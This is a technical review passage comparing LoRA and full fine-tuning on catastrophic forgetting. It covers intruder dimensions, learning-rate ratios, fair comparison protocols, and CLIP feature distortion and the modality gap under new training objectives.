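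A weight matrix can change a great deal without gaining a strong new direction. If its largest singular value is 10 and fine-tuning adds a single random direction with a singular value of 12, that direction will probably rank first, as an intruder. If an update of the same overall size is spread evenly over 400 directions, each has a singular value of only 0.6 (400 × 0.6² = 12²), which is too small to displace the leading pretrained vectors.

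In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used the singular values of a pretrained matrix to calculate how strong an update's leading direction must be before an intruder appears. For 18 adapters, the calculated threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82% of layers. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions respectively, and the strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to form an intruder. LoRA put a comparable amount of change into at most r directions and crossed the threshold in some layers.

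The share of adapted matrices with intruders varies widely between models. With the same training recipe and rank-256 adapters, it was 91% in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in the Qwen and Llama models, and zero in OLMo-2. Mistral's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 62.6% to 53.4%. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share of matrices with intruders to 27% and left its HellaSwag accuracy at 59.0%, with no loss on mathematics. Halving the rate made almost no difference in Qwen, which had little forgetting to begin with.

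Xie and Alanwar's work explains well why full fine-tuning has no intruders, but not why it forgets more. If anything, it makes the greater forgetting harder to explain, because concentrated change appears to be the more harmful kind. When they amplified the Mistral adapter only in layers above the threshold, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340, compared with 39 when they put the same total amount of change only in layers below it. In Qwen and Llama, amplifying the layers above the threshold was only about 1.5 times as harmful as amplifying those below it.

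Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, also found that spreading out an adapter's update helps. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa, adapting one MLP matrix per layer. Standard LoRA at the maximum rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. Adding a loss term that favors an even spread raised this to 668, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 19.6 to 15.3 while the fit to the training mixture improved. However, an adapter with a cap on its largest singular value reached almost the same perplexity, 15.7, so the benefit may come partly from limiting the strongest directions rather than from the even spread.

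They also compared all the singular vectors of three matrices, not only the top ten, and counted a match only when the cosine was at least 0.9. Directions without a pretrained match held 94% of the singular-value total in the fully fine-tuned matrices and 96% in the LoRA ones. Full fine-tuning may therefore leave the top few directions in place while disturbing most of the rest. The strict threshold weakens this evidence, however. If two pretrained singular vectors have nearly equal singular values, a tiny update can turn both by 45° within their shared plane. Each then has a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest pretrained vector, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before.

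Shuttleworth and colleagues found a more suggestive result of the same kind in Llama-2-7B trained on code, where full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of intruders once the count went beyond the strongest vectors. Biderman and colleagues, who also trained on code, saw full fine-tuning cause much more forgetting than LoRA.

A third answer is that some directions matter more to the pretrained model than others. Near the pretrained weights, a small change δ raises the old loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1, moving 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 0.5, the same as moving 1.0 along the second. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of this curvature to penalise changes in sensitive directions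 while training an adapter, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting. On this account, full fine-tuning could do a lot of harm through many small movements in sensitive directions, none of which would count as an intruder dimension.

The strongest pretrained singular vectors may be among the sensitive directions. *OPLoRA* (2025) assumes so, and forces the adapter's update to be orthogonal to them. The work on intruders suggests almost the opposite, since a strong update orthogonal to those vectors is a good candidate for an intruder. The two views are compatible if both kinds of change do damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues' control experiment suggests that they do, because forgetting also rose when they altered a pretrained singular vector. Full fine-tuning makes small changes to the pretrained singular vectors, which may explain some of its forgetting, but no experiment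 described here measures how much.

It is also unclear why LoRA concentrates its changes. It seems to do so partly because it multiplies two trained matrices, which exaggerates differences between their singular values. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze one matrix, A, with equal singular values and trained only the other, B, the number of strong intruder dimensions dropped sharply.

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) points to another possible cause, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Applied to A and B, it acts as a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values, whereas penalising full fine-tuning's distance from the pretrained weights acts on the sum of their squares. One singular value of 1 and four of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, but their sums are 1 and 2, so the LoRA penalty favours concentrating the update in fewer directions. Weight decay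 can't be the only cause, because Shuttleworth and colleagues trained their RoBERTa models without it and still found intruders.

Weight changes may not reliably predict forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. None of the measures of weight change they tried tracked forgetting consistently. A better predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy network and 71% in language models.

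Other researchers found a looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, though with only six runs for each model and task.

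## Low rank or small step: what a fair comparison requires

In RoBERTa and Mistral, a lower learning rate reduced LoRA's forgetting. This suggests that adapters may forget less than full fine-tuning because people train them more gently or because they learn less of the target task, rather than because their updates have low rank. If so, full fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate should preserve just as much. If low rank itself protects the model, LoRA should still forget less when both methods have learned the task equally well at well-chosen learning rates. All the experiments on this question described here used language-only models.

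### Equal learning rates give unequal steps

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a whole weight matrix, with one entry per weight. Under plain gradient descent, one step of full fine-tuning at learning rate η changes the matrix by −ηG. LoRA's first step changes only B, which starts at zero:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ.
2. B moves from zero to −η(α/r)GAᵀ.
3. Multiplying the new B by A and by α/r gives the change in the weight matrix:

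ΔW = −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

The size of this step depends on how A is initialized. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) assumes random entries with variance 1/k, where k is the number of input dimensions. Each row of A then has a length of about 1 and is nearly orthogonal to the others, so AᵀA roughly projects the gradient onto r random directions out of k. On average, this keeps a fraction r/k of the gradient's squared norm.

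In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, an adapter with rank 16 and an α of 32 has (α/r)² = 4 and r/k = 1/256. At the same learning rate, LoRA's first step is 4 × √(1/256) = 1/4 as long as that of full fine-tuning and lowers the loss by about 4 × 1/256 = 1/64 as much. To lower the loss by the same amount, LoRA would need a learning rate 64 times higher, and it would then move the weights 16 times as far as full fine-tuning does.

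In practice, most people use Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Chen and colleagues approximate Adam by keeping only the sign of each entry. Full fine-tuning then changes every weight by η, however large or small its gradient. LoRA changes every entry of B by η, so its first step is

ΔW = −η(α/r) sign(GAᵀ)A

Adam cancels the factor of α/r in the gradient, so only one factor remains. Doubling α therefore doubles the length of the first step, but would quadruple it under plain gradient descent. In the example above, LoRA's first step with Adam is about 1/8 as long as that of full fine-tuning.

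If α is always twice the rank, the length of this step also grows with the square root of the rank, so the first step is eight times as long for an adapter of rank 512 as for one of rank 8. An experiment that varies the rank at a fixed learning rate therefore varies the step size as well.

### The factor of ten

These calculations describe only the first step. The adapter changes faster once A starts to move too, so the best learning rate for a whole run has to come from experiments.

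Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying a range of learning rates for each configuration. LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. Preliminary evidence pointed to a ratio of about 15 for runs of up to roughly 100 steps, which makes sense if adapters start slowly.

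Nobody has fully explained the ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derived a ratio that depends on the model's width, but the ratio it measured did not. Chen and colleagues' theory also implies a dependence on width, since the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the width for standard LoRA and to the width itself for full fine-tuning. Their analysis suggests that the two rates should scale in the same way if B starts with random values, A starts with zeros, and the multiplier in front of BA is 1. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on instructions with this set-up, the best rates for the two methods coincided.

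The ratio also seems to apply to a model's behavior after training, not only to its loss. In one experiment in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 to respond in German, LoRA behaved like full fine-tuning when LoRA's learning rate was roughly eight times higher.

With well-chosen learning rates, LoRA need not learn less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the two performed equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets when the adapters covered all the layers, especially the MLP matrices, and had enough capacity for the data. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. Even when both conditions were met, large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

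Thinking Machines Lab roughly estimates an adapter's capacity by assuming that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, enough to memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining would far exceed that, which may explain why LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning there. Their instruction-tuning datasets would fit easily.

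*LoRA Without Regret* measured learning but not forgetting. Its results show when LoRA and full fine-tuning can learn equally well, and a comparison of forgetting is most informative in those cases.

### Three ways to compare the methods

Researchers can compare the two methods at the same learning rate, at the same target accuracy, or across the full range of trade-offs each can reach. These protocols can lead to opposite conclusions from the same runs. In the invented example below, the pretrained model has a general score of 63, and higher scores are better.

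| Learning rate | Full: target | Full: general | LoRA: target | LoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 58 | 62 | 40 | 62 |
| 0.00002 | 60 | 60 | 48 | 62 |
| 0.0001 | 62 | 52 | 58 | 61 |
| 0.0002 | 61 | 45 | 60 | 58 |

When both methods use a learning rate of 0.0001, LoRA keeps nine more points of general ability than full fine-tuning. But that rate is high for full fine-tuning and moderate for LoRA, so using it for both makes LoRA look better at preserving old abilities and worse at learning new ones. This mistake is also common outside research. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA.

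Comparing the two methods at equal target accuracy removes the objection that LoRA has learned less, but the result still depends on which runs one compares. At a target score of 60, full fine-tuning keeps 60 points of general ability and LoRA keeps 58. If the researcher had trained the full model only at a learning rate of 0.0002, its target score of 61 would look close enough to LoRA's 60 for a fair comparison, and LoRA would seem to preserve general ability better by 13 points.

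Real models show the same dependence on the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters each on assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had turned further from their original directions.

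Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single steps. As the step size grows, the features move roughly in proportion, but the loss improves with diminishing returns. For example, suppose a step of size s moves the features by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. Ten steps of 0.1 lower the loss by 0.95 and move the features by 1. Two steps of 1 lower the loss by about as much, 1.0, but move the features by 2.

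**Comparing whole frontiers** means training each method at many learning rates, saving checkpoints along the way, and plotting learning against forgetting. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beats on both measures. In the example, for every LoRA run, some full fine-tuning run does at least as well on both measures, so full fine-tuning has the better frontier.

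This is the fairest of the three tests of what each method can do, but it is still biased. Extra runs can only improve a frontier, so the test favors the method with more runs or a better-chosen range of rates. A frontier also shows little about how the methods perform at default settings, and someone who never measures forgetting can't tell which full fine-tuning checkpoint to keep.

As a shortcut, many papers report each method at the learning rate that gives the best target score. In the example, that means comparing full fine-tuning at 0.0001 with LoRA at 0.0002, which makes LoRA appear to learn less and forget less. But several rates may give nearly the same target score and very different amounts of forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other adapter methods in 12 settings. LoRA forgot least in nine of them, but it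 forgot most in one where the learning rate selected for it was unusually high.

### Equal learning rates: BERT on four tasks in a row

The largest advantage for LoRA comes from an experiment with equal learning rates. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on four text classification tasks in sequence. The adapters had rank 8 and covered the query and value matrices. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, averaged over the first three tasks. Over five repetitions, forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. With RoBERTa, the figures were 24.2% and 1.7%.

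However, the fully fine-tuned BERT had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5% for LoRA. Just after training on each task, average accuracy was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA, calculated by adding back what each model later forgot. Always giving each task's most common answer would also score roughly 60%, so the LoRA models may have forgotten less because they had learned very little.

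The likely reason is that both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for fully fine-tuning BERT but very low for LoRA. The experiment shows that LoRA at this setting leaves a model nearly undisturbed, but it can't show that low rank is the cause. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequential experiment, both methods learned the first task equally well, but LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did.

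Pandey also doubts that low rank is the main cause, for a different reason. Training only the classifier on top of a frozen BERT involves no low-rank update, yet it led to 3.1% forgetting, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in the same set of runs. Also training the last layer in full raised forgetting to 13.2%. Pandey concludes that freezing nearly all the weights is what protects the earlier tasks. This fits the data, but freezing also limits learning, so these runs don't separate the two explanations either.

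### Equal learning: exam questions and translation

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) matched the two methods almost exactly on learning. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions from four datasets, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. They measured learning as the number of these questions it answered correctly after training, and forgetting as the number of questions it had originally answered correctly but now got wrong.

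| Dataset | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

LoRA forgot slightly less on two datasets and slightly more on the other two, and the totals were almost identical. To learn as much as full fine-tuning, LoRA used a learning rate 50 to 5,000 times higher, depending on the full run's rate.

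The main weakness of this comparison is that both methods used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which few people choose for language models. When Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same model with Adam, it learned 647 of the MMLU questions and forgot 203, almost four times as much learning as with SGD for nearly the same amount of forgetting. They report no LoRA runs with Adam. The experiment shows that LoRA has no automatic advantage at equal learning, but the balance could be different with Adam, the optimiser most people use.

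Translation provides a more realistic test. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested it on language pairs missing from the training data, such as Czech to German. They trained on either 117,000 or 54 million sentence pairs, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. Forgetting was minimal with the smaller dataset and more severe with the larger one, but the two methods caused comparable amounts in both cases.

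LoRA's learning rate was only five times that of full fine-tuning. If the right ratio is about ten, LoRA was trained more gently, which should have helped it forget less. It forgot a similar amount, which is informative, but Liu and Niehues judged this from plots of translation quality and did not compare runs that had learned the same amount.

They suggest that LoRA helped in Biderman and colleagues' experiments because code and mathematics are far from what the model already does, while translation is close to it. The equal forgetting in those experiments after continued pretraining on mathematical web pages fits this idea, but nobody in these studies tested it directly.

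### The whole frontier: full fine-tuning comes out ahead

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared whole frontiers. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, some with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and some with Muon, so they knew each model's pretraining optimiser. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions, mathematics or code. The LoRA runs used ranks from 4 to 128. They measured forgetting as the loss on text from the pretraining dataset.

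Full fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The same held for Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with AdamW, using LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256. The learning rates don't seem to have favoured full fine-tuning. The lowest rate for LoRA on Llama was only five times the lowest for full fine-tuning, so some of the LoRA runs were gentle too.

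This result appears to contradict Biderman and colleagues, whose mathematics set-up Liu and colleagues largely followed. Liu and colleagues argue that both results are right. When they compared the methods, each at the learning rate that gave its best mathematics score, they too found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. At smaller rates, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and forgot less. They cite Rofin and colleagues as further evidence that the learning rate matters this much.

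Their reproduction also shows how easily the choice of learning rate can distort a comparison. LoRA seemed to forget more at rank 64 than at rank 256 because training at rank 256 had failed at the highest learning rate, so its best remaining run used a lower one.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports a similar comparison on Llama-2-7B, using rank-8 adapters for LoRA and the best learning rate for each method. After training on mathematics, the model's average score on five common-sense and science tests fell from 63.5% to 57.7% with LoRA and to 56.8% with full fine-tuning. Its mathematics score was 59.6% with LoRA and 61.7% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's smaller loss and lower mathematics score would be expected if full fine-tuning had simply trained the model further, but they are also compatible with a small benefit from low rank.

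Liu and colleagues attribute their result to how the optimiser shapes a model during pretraining. They approximate forgetting in a layer by the average of ½‖ΔWx‖², where x is an input that the layer receives on pretraining text. In models pretrained with AdamW, these inputs tend to be sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones. Full fine-tuning with Adam changes all the weights by roughly similar small amounts, which alters the layer's outputs relatively little when its inputs are sparse. For example, if every weight changes by η, each output shifts by η for an input whose only nonzero entry is 1, but by up to 10η for an input of the same length spread over 100 entries of 0.1. A product of two thin matrices generally can't produce such an even update, so LoRA loses this benefit.

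The argument depends on several simplifying assumptions, and most of the experiments used models with about 123 million parameters. If it holds, full fine-tuning may also lose its advantage with a different optimiser. In Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, models trained with SGD forgot far more than those trained with AdamW or Muon at the same level of learning, which is another reason not to generalise from Yang and colleagues' SGD runs.

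Even so, the results for different ranks count against the idea that low rank protects a model. If low rank preserved old abilities, the lowest ranks should have done best when Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate at each rank, but higher ranks generally had better frontiers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found that forgetting with Adam rose steadily with the rank of the adapter, but its experiments kept the learning rate fixed and set α to twice the rank, so the higher ranks also took larger steps.

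## How a new training objective loosens the match between images and text

The rank and size of an update limit how a model can change, but the training loss determines which changes it makes. Fine-tuning normally replaces both the loss and the data of pretraining, which is called objective mismatch. CLIP's contrastive loss kept images close to their captions. Fine-tuning CLIP as a classifier usually involves a loss that does this only for the target task's captions, or not at all.

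### What cross-entropy over class captions constrains

EuroSAT is a set of satellite photographs in ten categories. To fine-tune CLIP on it, one can freeze the text encoder, write a caption for each category, and train the image encoder to give each photograph its highest score with the right caption. Let v be the photograph's embedding, tₖ the embedding of caption k, y the right category and c the scale factor. The cross-entropy loss is

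L = −log( exp(c v·t_y) / Σₖ exp(c v·tₖ) )

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c v·t_y) gives

L = log Σₖ exp( c v·(tₖ − t_y) )

The captions now appear only as differences. K captions have at most K − 1 independent differences, since any other difference is a combination of those. Ten captions in a 512-dimensional space therefore constrain at most 9 directions.

CLIP scales embeddings to length 1, which complicates this slightly. The embedding v is the sum of a part a within the 9 directions and a part b at right angles to them. The loss depends only on a, but the squared lengths of a and b must add up to 1, so lengthening a shortens b. Training therefore affects how long b is, but b can point anywhere in the other 503 dimensions without changing the loss.

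For example, suppose embeddings have three dimensions. The captions "forest" and "lake" lie at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and the captions "rose" and "tulip" at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). Each image starts with the same embedding as its caption. If fine-tuning on forests and lakes flips the sign of every image's second coordinate, the loss doesn't change, because that coordinate is 0 for forests and lakes. But images of roses now match "tulip", and vice versa.

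Pretraining constrains the embeddings much more than fine-tuning with cross-entropy does. The varied captions in a batch of 32,768 can differ in all 512 dimensions. The contrastive loss also compares each caption's scores across images, which cross-entropy does not. If an image's score rises by the same amount with every caption, cross-entropy stays the same, but in pretraining that image would become a stronger false match for other images' captions.

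Many fine-tuning runs, including those in both CLIP studies described earlier, train a new linear classifier instead. The score for category k is then wₖ·v, where wₖ is a list of trainable weights, and the loss doesn't use text. Applying the same rotation to all the image embeddings and all the wₖ leaves every score unchanged, even if no image still matches its caption. Starting each wₖ at a caption's embedding helps at first, but the loss doesn't keep it there.

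This freedom allows the embeddings to drift but doesn't cause them to. If training could adjust each embedding separately, it would never turn b, because the gradient with respect to v lies within the 9 directions. But training adjusts weights that all images share, so a flower's features move whenever they overlap with those of a satellite photograph. Pretraining would correct any harmful movement because later batches would include flowers with their captions, but fine-tuning on satellite photographs doesn't include them.

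Fine-tuning on ImageNet also causes damage, even though its 1,000 class captions could span all 512 dimensions. The number of constrained directions therefore can't fully explain it. A loss that constrains every direction still does so only for the kinds of images in the training set.

### Why a random classifier distorts features

A new classifier causes a second problem: it starts out wrong, and the features change to compensate. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved this for a simple model that computes hᵀEx. Here x is the input, the matrix E turns it into k features, and the "head" h combines the features into one output. The proof makes these assumptions:

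- The pretrained E is within a distance ε of an ideal feature matrix, apart from a rotation.
- The training inputs leave more than k directions of the input space uncovered, while the test inputs cover every direction.
- Training minimises squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The head starts at zero or at random values.

With training inputs as the rows of X and correct outputs in Y, the gradient for E is 2h(XEᵀh − Y)ᵀX. Each row of this gradient is a combination of training inputs. Inputs orthogonal to every training input therefore keep their pretrained features while the features of the training inputs change, and the same head has to work with both.

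In a simple two-dimensional case, the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained features, E = (0.71, 0.71), are perfect, and a head of 1.41 maps them to this output. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with output 1.

| Training | Final head | Final E | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| Head and features together, head starts at 0 | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | 1 | 0.62 |
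| Head first, then both | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |

When both train together, the head and the first entry of E grow until their product is 1, at which point the head has reached only 0.88. The second entry of E never receives a gradient, so the output for (0, 1) is 0.88 × 0.71, or about 0.62, instead of 1. Training the head first leaves no error to change the features, so they stay where they were.

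Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on the test error L_test at every moment of training:

√L_test ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

The key quantity, φ, is the error in the initial head h₀ relative to the ideal head h\*, defined by φ² = |(h₀·h\*)² − (h\*·h\*)²|. The vector w contains the ideal model's overall weights, σ measures how well the test inputs cover their least common direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. If h₀ equals h\*, φ is zero and the bound does not imply any error.

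Since the bound holds for infinitely small steps and at every stopping point, neither a low learning rate nor early stopping solves the problem in this model. The evidence that low learning rates reduce forgetting in language models doesn't necessarily contradict this, because generative language models normally keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning and so have no random head to compensate for.

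Kumar and colleagues then tested the remedy on real networks. They used six training sets and ten test sets of "shifted" images, which show the same categories in a different style, place or setting. They chose the learning rates based on accuracy on images similar to the training images.

| Training | Accuracy, images like the training set | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
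| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The network trained on ImageNet was a CLIP model. On drawings and other renditions of ImageNet categories, it scored 52.4% after full fine-tuning and 70.6% with only the head trained. Full fine-tuning scored higher only on the two shifted sets that closely resembled the training images. Stopping each run at its best point for the shifted images narrowed the average gap to 61.3% for full fine-tuning against 67.1% for training only the head.

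Measurements of the features partly support this account. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like those in the training set and 0.0167 for images from a shifted distribution. Training the head first reduced both figures to about 0.001, so a better initial head does protect the features. However, the theorem relies on some features not moving at all, and the features of shifted images moved almost as much as the others. The tests also used only categories from the training set, so they don't show whether CLIP could still match images from other categories to their captions.

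This argument does not depend on low rank. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the gradient for E is a column vector times a row vector, so every step of full fine-tuning already has rank 1. The whole harmful change in the two-dimensional example also has rank 1, so a rank-1 adapter could reproduce it exactly.

Full fine-tuning keeps its feature updates within the span of the training inputs, so it doesn't change the features of inputs orthogonal to all the training data. LoRA can change them, because its matrix A starts with random rows, which generally extend outside that span. LoRA would distort features less than full fine-tuning only if it fitted the task with smaller changes. Training the head first should help LoRA for the same reason it helps full fine-tuning.

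### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

An obvious way to avoid objective mismatch is to keep the pretraining objective during fine-tuning. In an early test of this, *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned each label into a caption and continued CLIP's contrastive training on the image-caption pairs, updating both encoders. They compared this with the standard method, which in their setup updated the image encoder and a classifier initialized from the caption embeddings.

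| Training on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy, five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 58.7% |
| Standard full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% |
| Head first, then full | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 82.6% | 60.2% |

Keeping the contrastive loss prevented the drop in performance on shifted images, but so did training the head first. To isolate the effect of the loss, Goyal and colleagues also trained both encoders with cross-entropy over the same captions. On wildlife camera photographs, cross-entropy scored 2 points lower than the contrastive loss on images like those in training and 0.6 points lower on shifted images. Freezing the text encoder while keeping the contrastive loss lowered the scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively.

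They attribute the gains to matching pretraining exactly, though they say the effect is poorly understood. The method has an apparent flaw in that it pushes an image away from the captions of other images in its category. When they removed this flaw in one test, accuracy on a two-category task fell by 1.3 points.

The contrastive loss restores few of the missing constraints. With one caption for each of ten categories, it depends on the ten caption embeddings as well as their differences, which adds at most one direction to the nine spanned by the differences. The data still contain no flowers or cars, so the loss can't directly preserve the match between those images and text.

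### What happens to the modality gap

Cross-entropy tends to widen the modality gap, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, the loss keeps falling as the cosines between images and wrong captions fall, even though most cosines in the pretrained model already lie between 0 and about 0.3. Second, each caption is wrong for most of the images. With ten equally common categories, training pulls a caption towards a tenth of the images and pushes it away from the rest.

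In one experiment, CLIP was trained on 100 ImageNet categories, ten at a time. On the final group of ten, the average cosine between images and wrong captions fell from 0.172 to 0.058, while the cosine with the right caption barely changed (0.316 to 0.304). This separated the final group's categories more clearly, but accuracy across all 100 categories fell from 75.4% before the training to 72.7% after it.

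Huang and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on the key and value matrices, so low rank did not prevent the damage. Because they didn't run full fine-tuning for comparison, their results can't show which method widens the gap more.

During training on a task, the cosine similarity between an image and its correct caption rose first, and its similarity to wrong captions began to fall later. Huang and colleagues therefore limited the number of passes over the data so that the wrong-caption similarity changed by no more than 10%. This raised the final accuracy from 72.7% to 76.9%, though the benefit may simply come from training less.

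Forcing the gap between image and text embeddings to close also did harm. Adding a loss that pulled images towards their captions raised the cosine similarities, but the model still forgot earlier categories. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly found that directly minimising the distance between matched pairs lowered zero-shot accuracy. A changing gap therefore seems to be a sign that fine-tuning has disturbed the embeddings, and correcting the gap alone doesn't undo the disturbance.

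Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, tracked CLIP as it was trained on 11 datasets in sequence. The gap shifted on datasets the model was not currently learning. Methods that kept the gap more stable also preserved more accuracy and were better at finding the right caption for a photograph. The study compared only a few methods, which differed in many other ways, so this correlation is weak evidence that changes in the gap cause forgetting.

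They also tested an extra loss meant to preserve the original CLIP's match between images and text. They used a frozen copy of that model as a teacher and 1,000 ImageNet images as reference data. The loss trained the new model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for which caption fits each image and which image fits each caption. When they added it to a method that already restricted weight changes to protect earlier tasks, average accuracy on datasets the model had not yet trained on rose from 61.3% to 65.2%, almost matching the original CLIP's 65.4%.

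The new model reached only 61.5% when trained to reproduce the teacher's features instead. Peng and colleagues' result suggests that preserving the relations between images and captions matters more than preserving the features themselves. It also supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning does damage partly because its loss has no term that preserves those relations.

### Divergence from the original outputs

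Fine-tuning a vision-language model usually keeps the loss it was trained with. The data can still create a mismatch if the new answers differ greatly from what the model would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, which is consistent with this.

Shenfeld and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the digit task, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer "0" for a picture of a 4. Many different distributions of answers could therefore reach perfect accuracy.

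Suppose the network initially gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "0" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.5. Raising the two even answers to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the network always right, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the original. Always answering "0" is just as accurate but has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning fits whatever labels it is given.

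When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the labels with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Divergence explained far more of the variation in forgetting than changes in the network's internal activations (52–55%) or weights (34–58%) did. All the methods produced full-rank weight changes, so the experiment doesn't test whether low rank helps.

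In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how training on correct answers can still cause forgetting. In their linear classifier, "4" and "four" count as the same answer in different styles. Supervised fine-tuning learns the teacher's preferred style as well as the answer. If that preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, and the new inputs are off-centre, the learned style can push the classifier towards the wrong answer on an old task. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not have this effect if the classifier starts with no preferred style. The proof covers only the early part of training on the new task.

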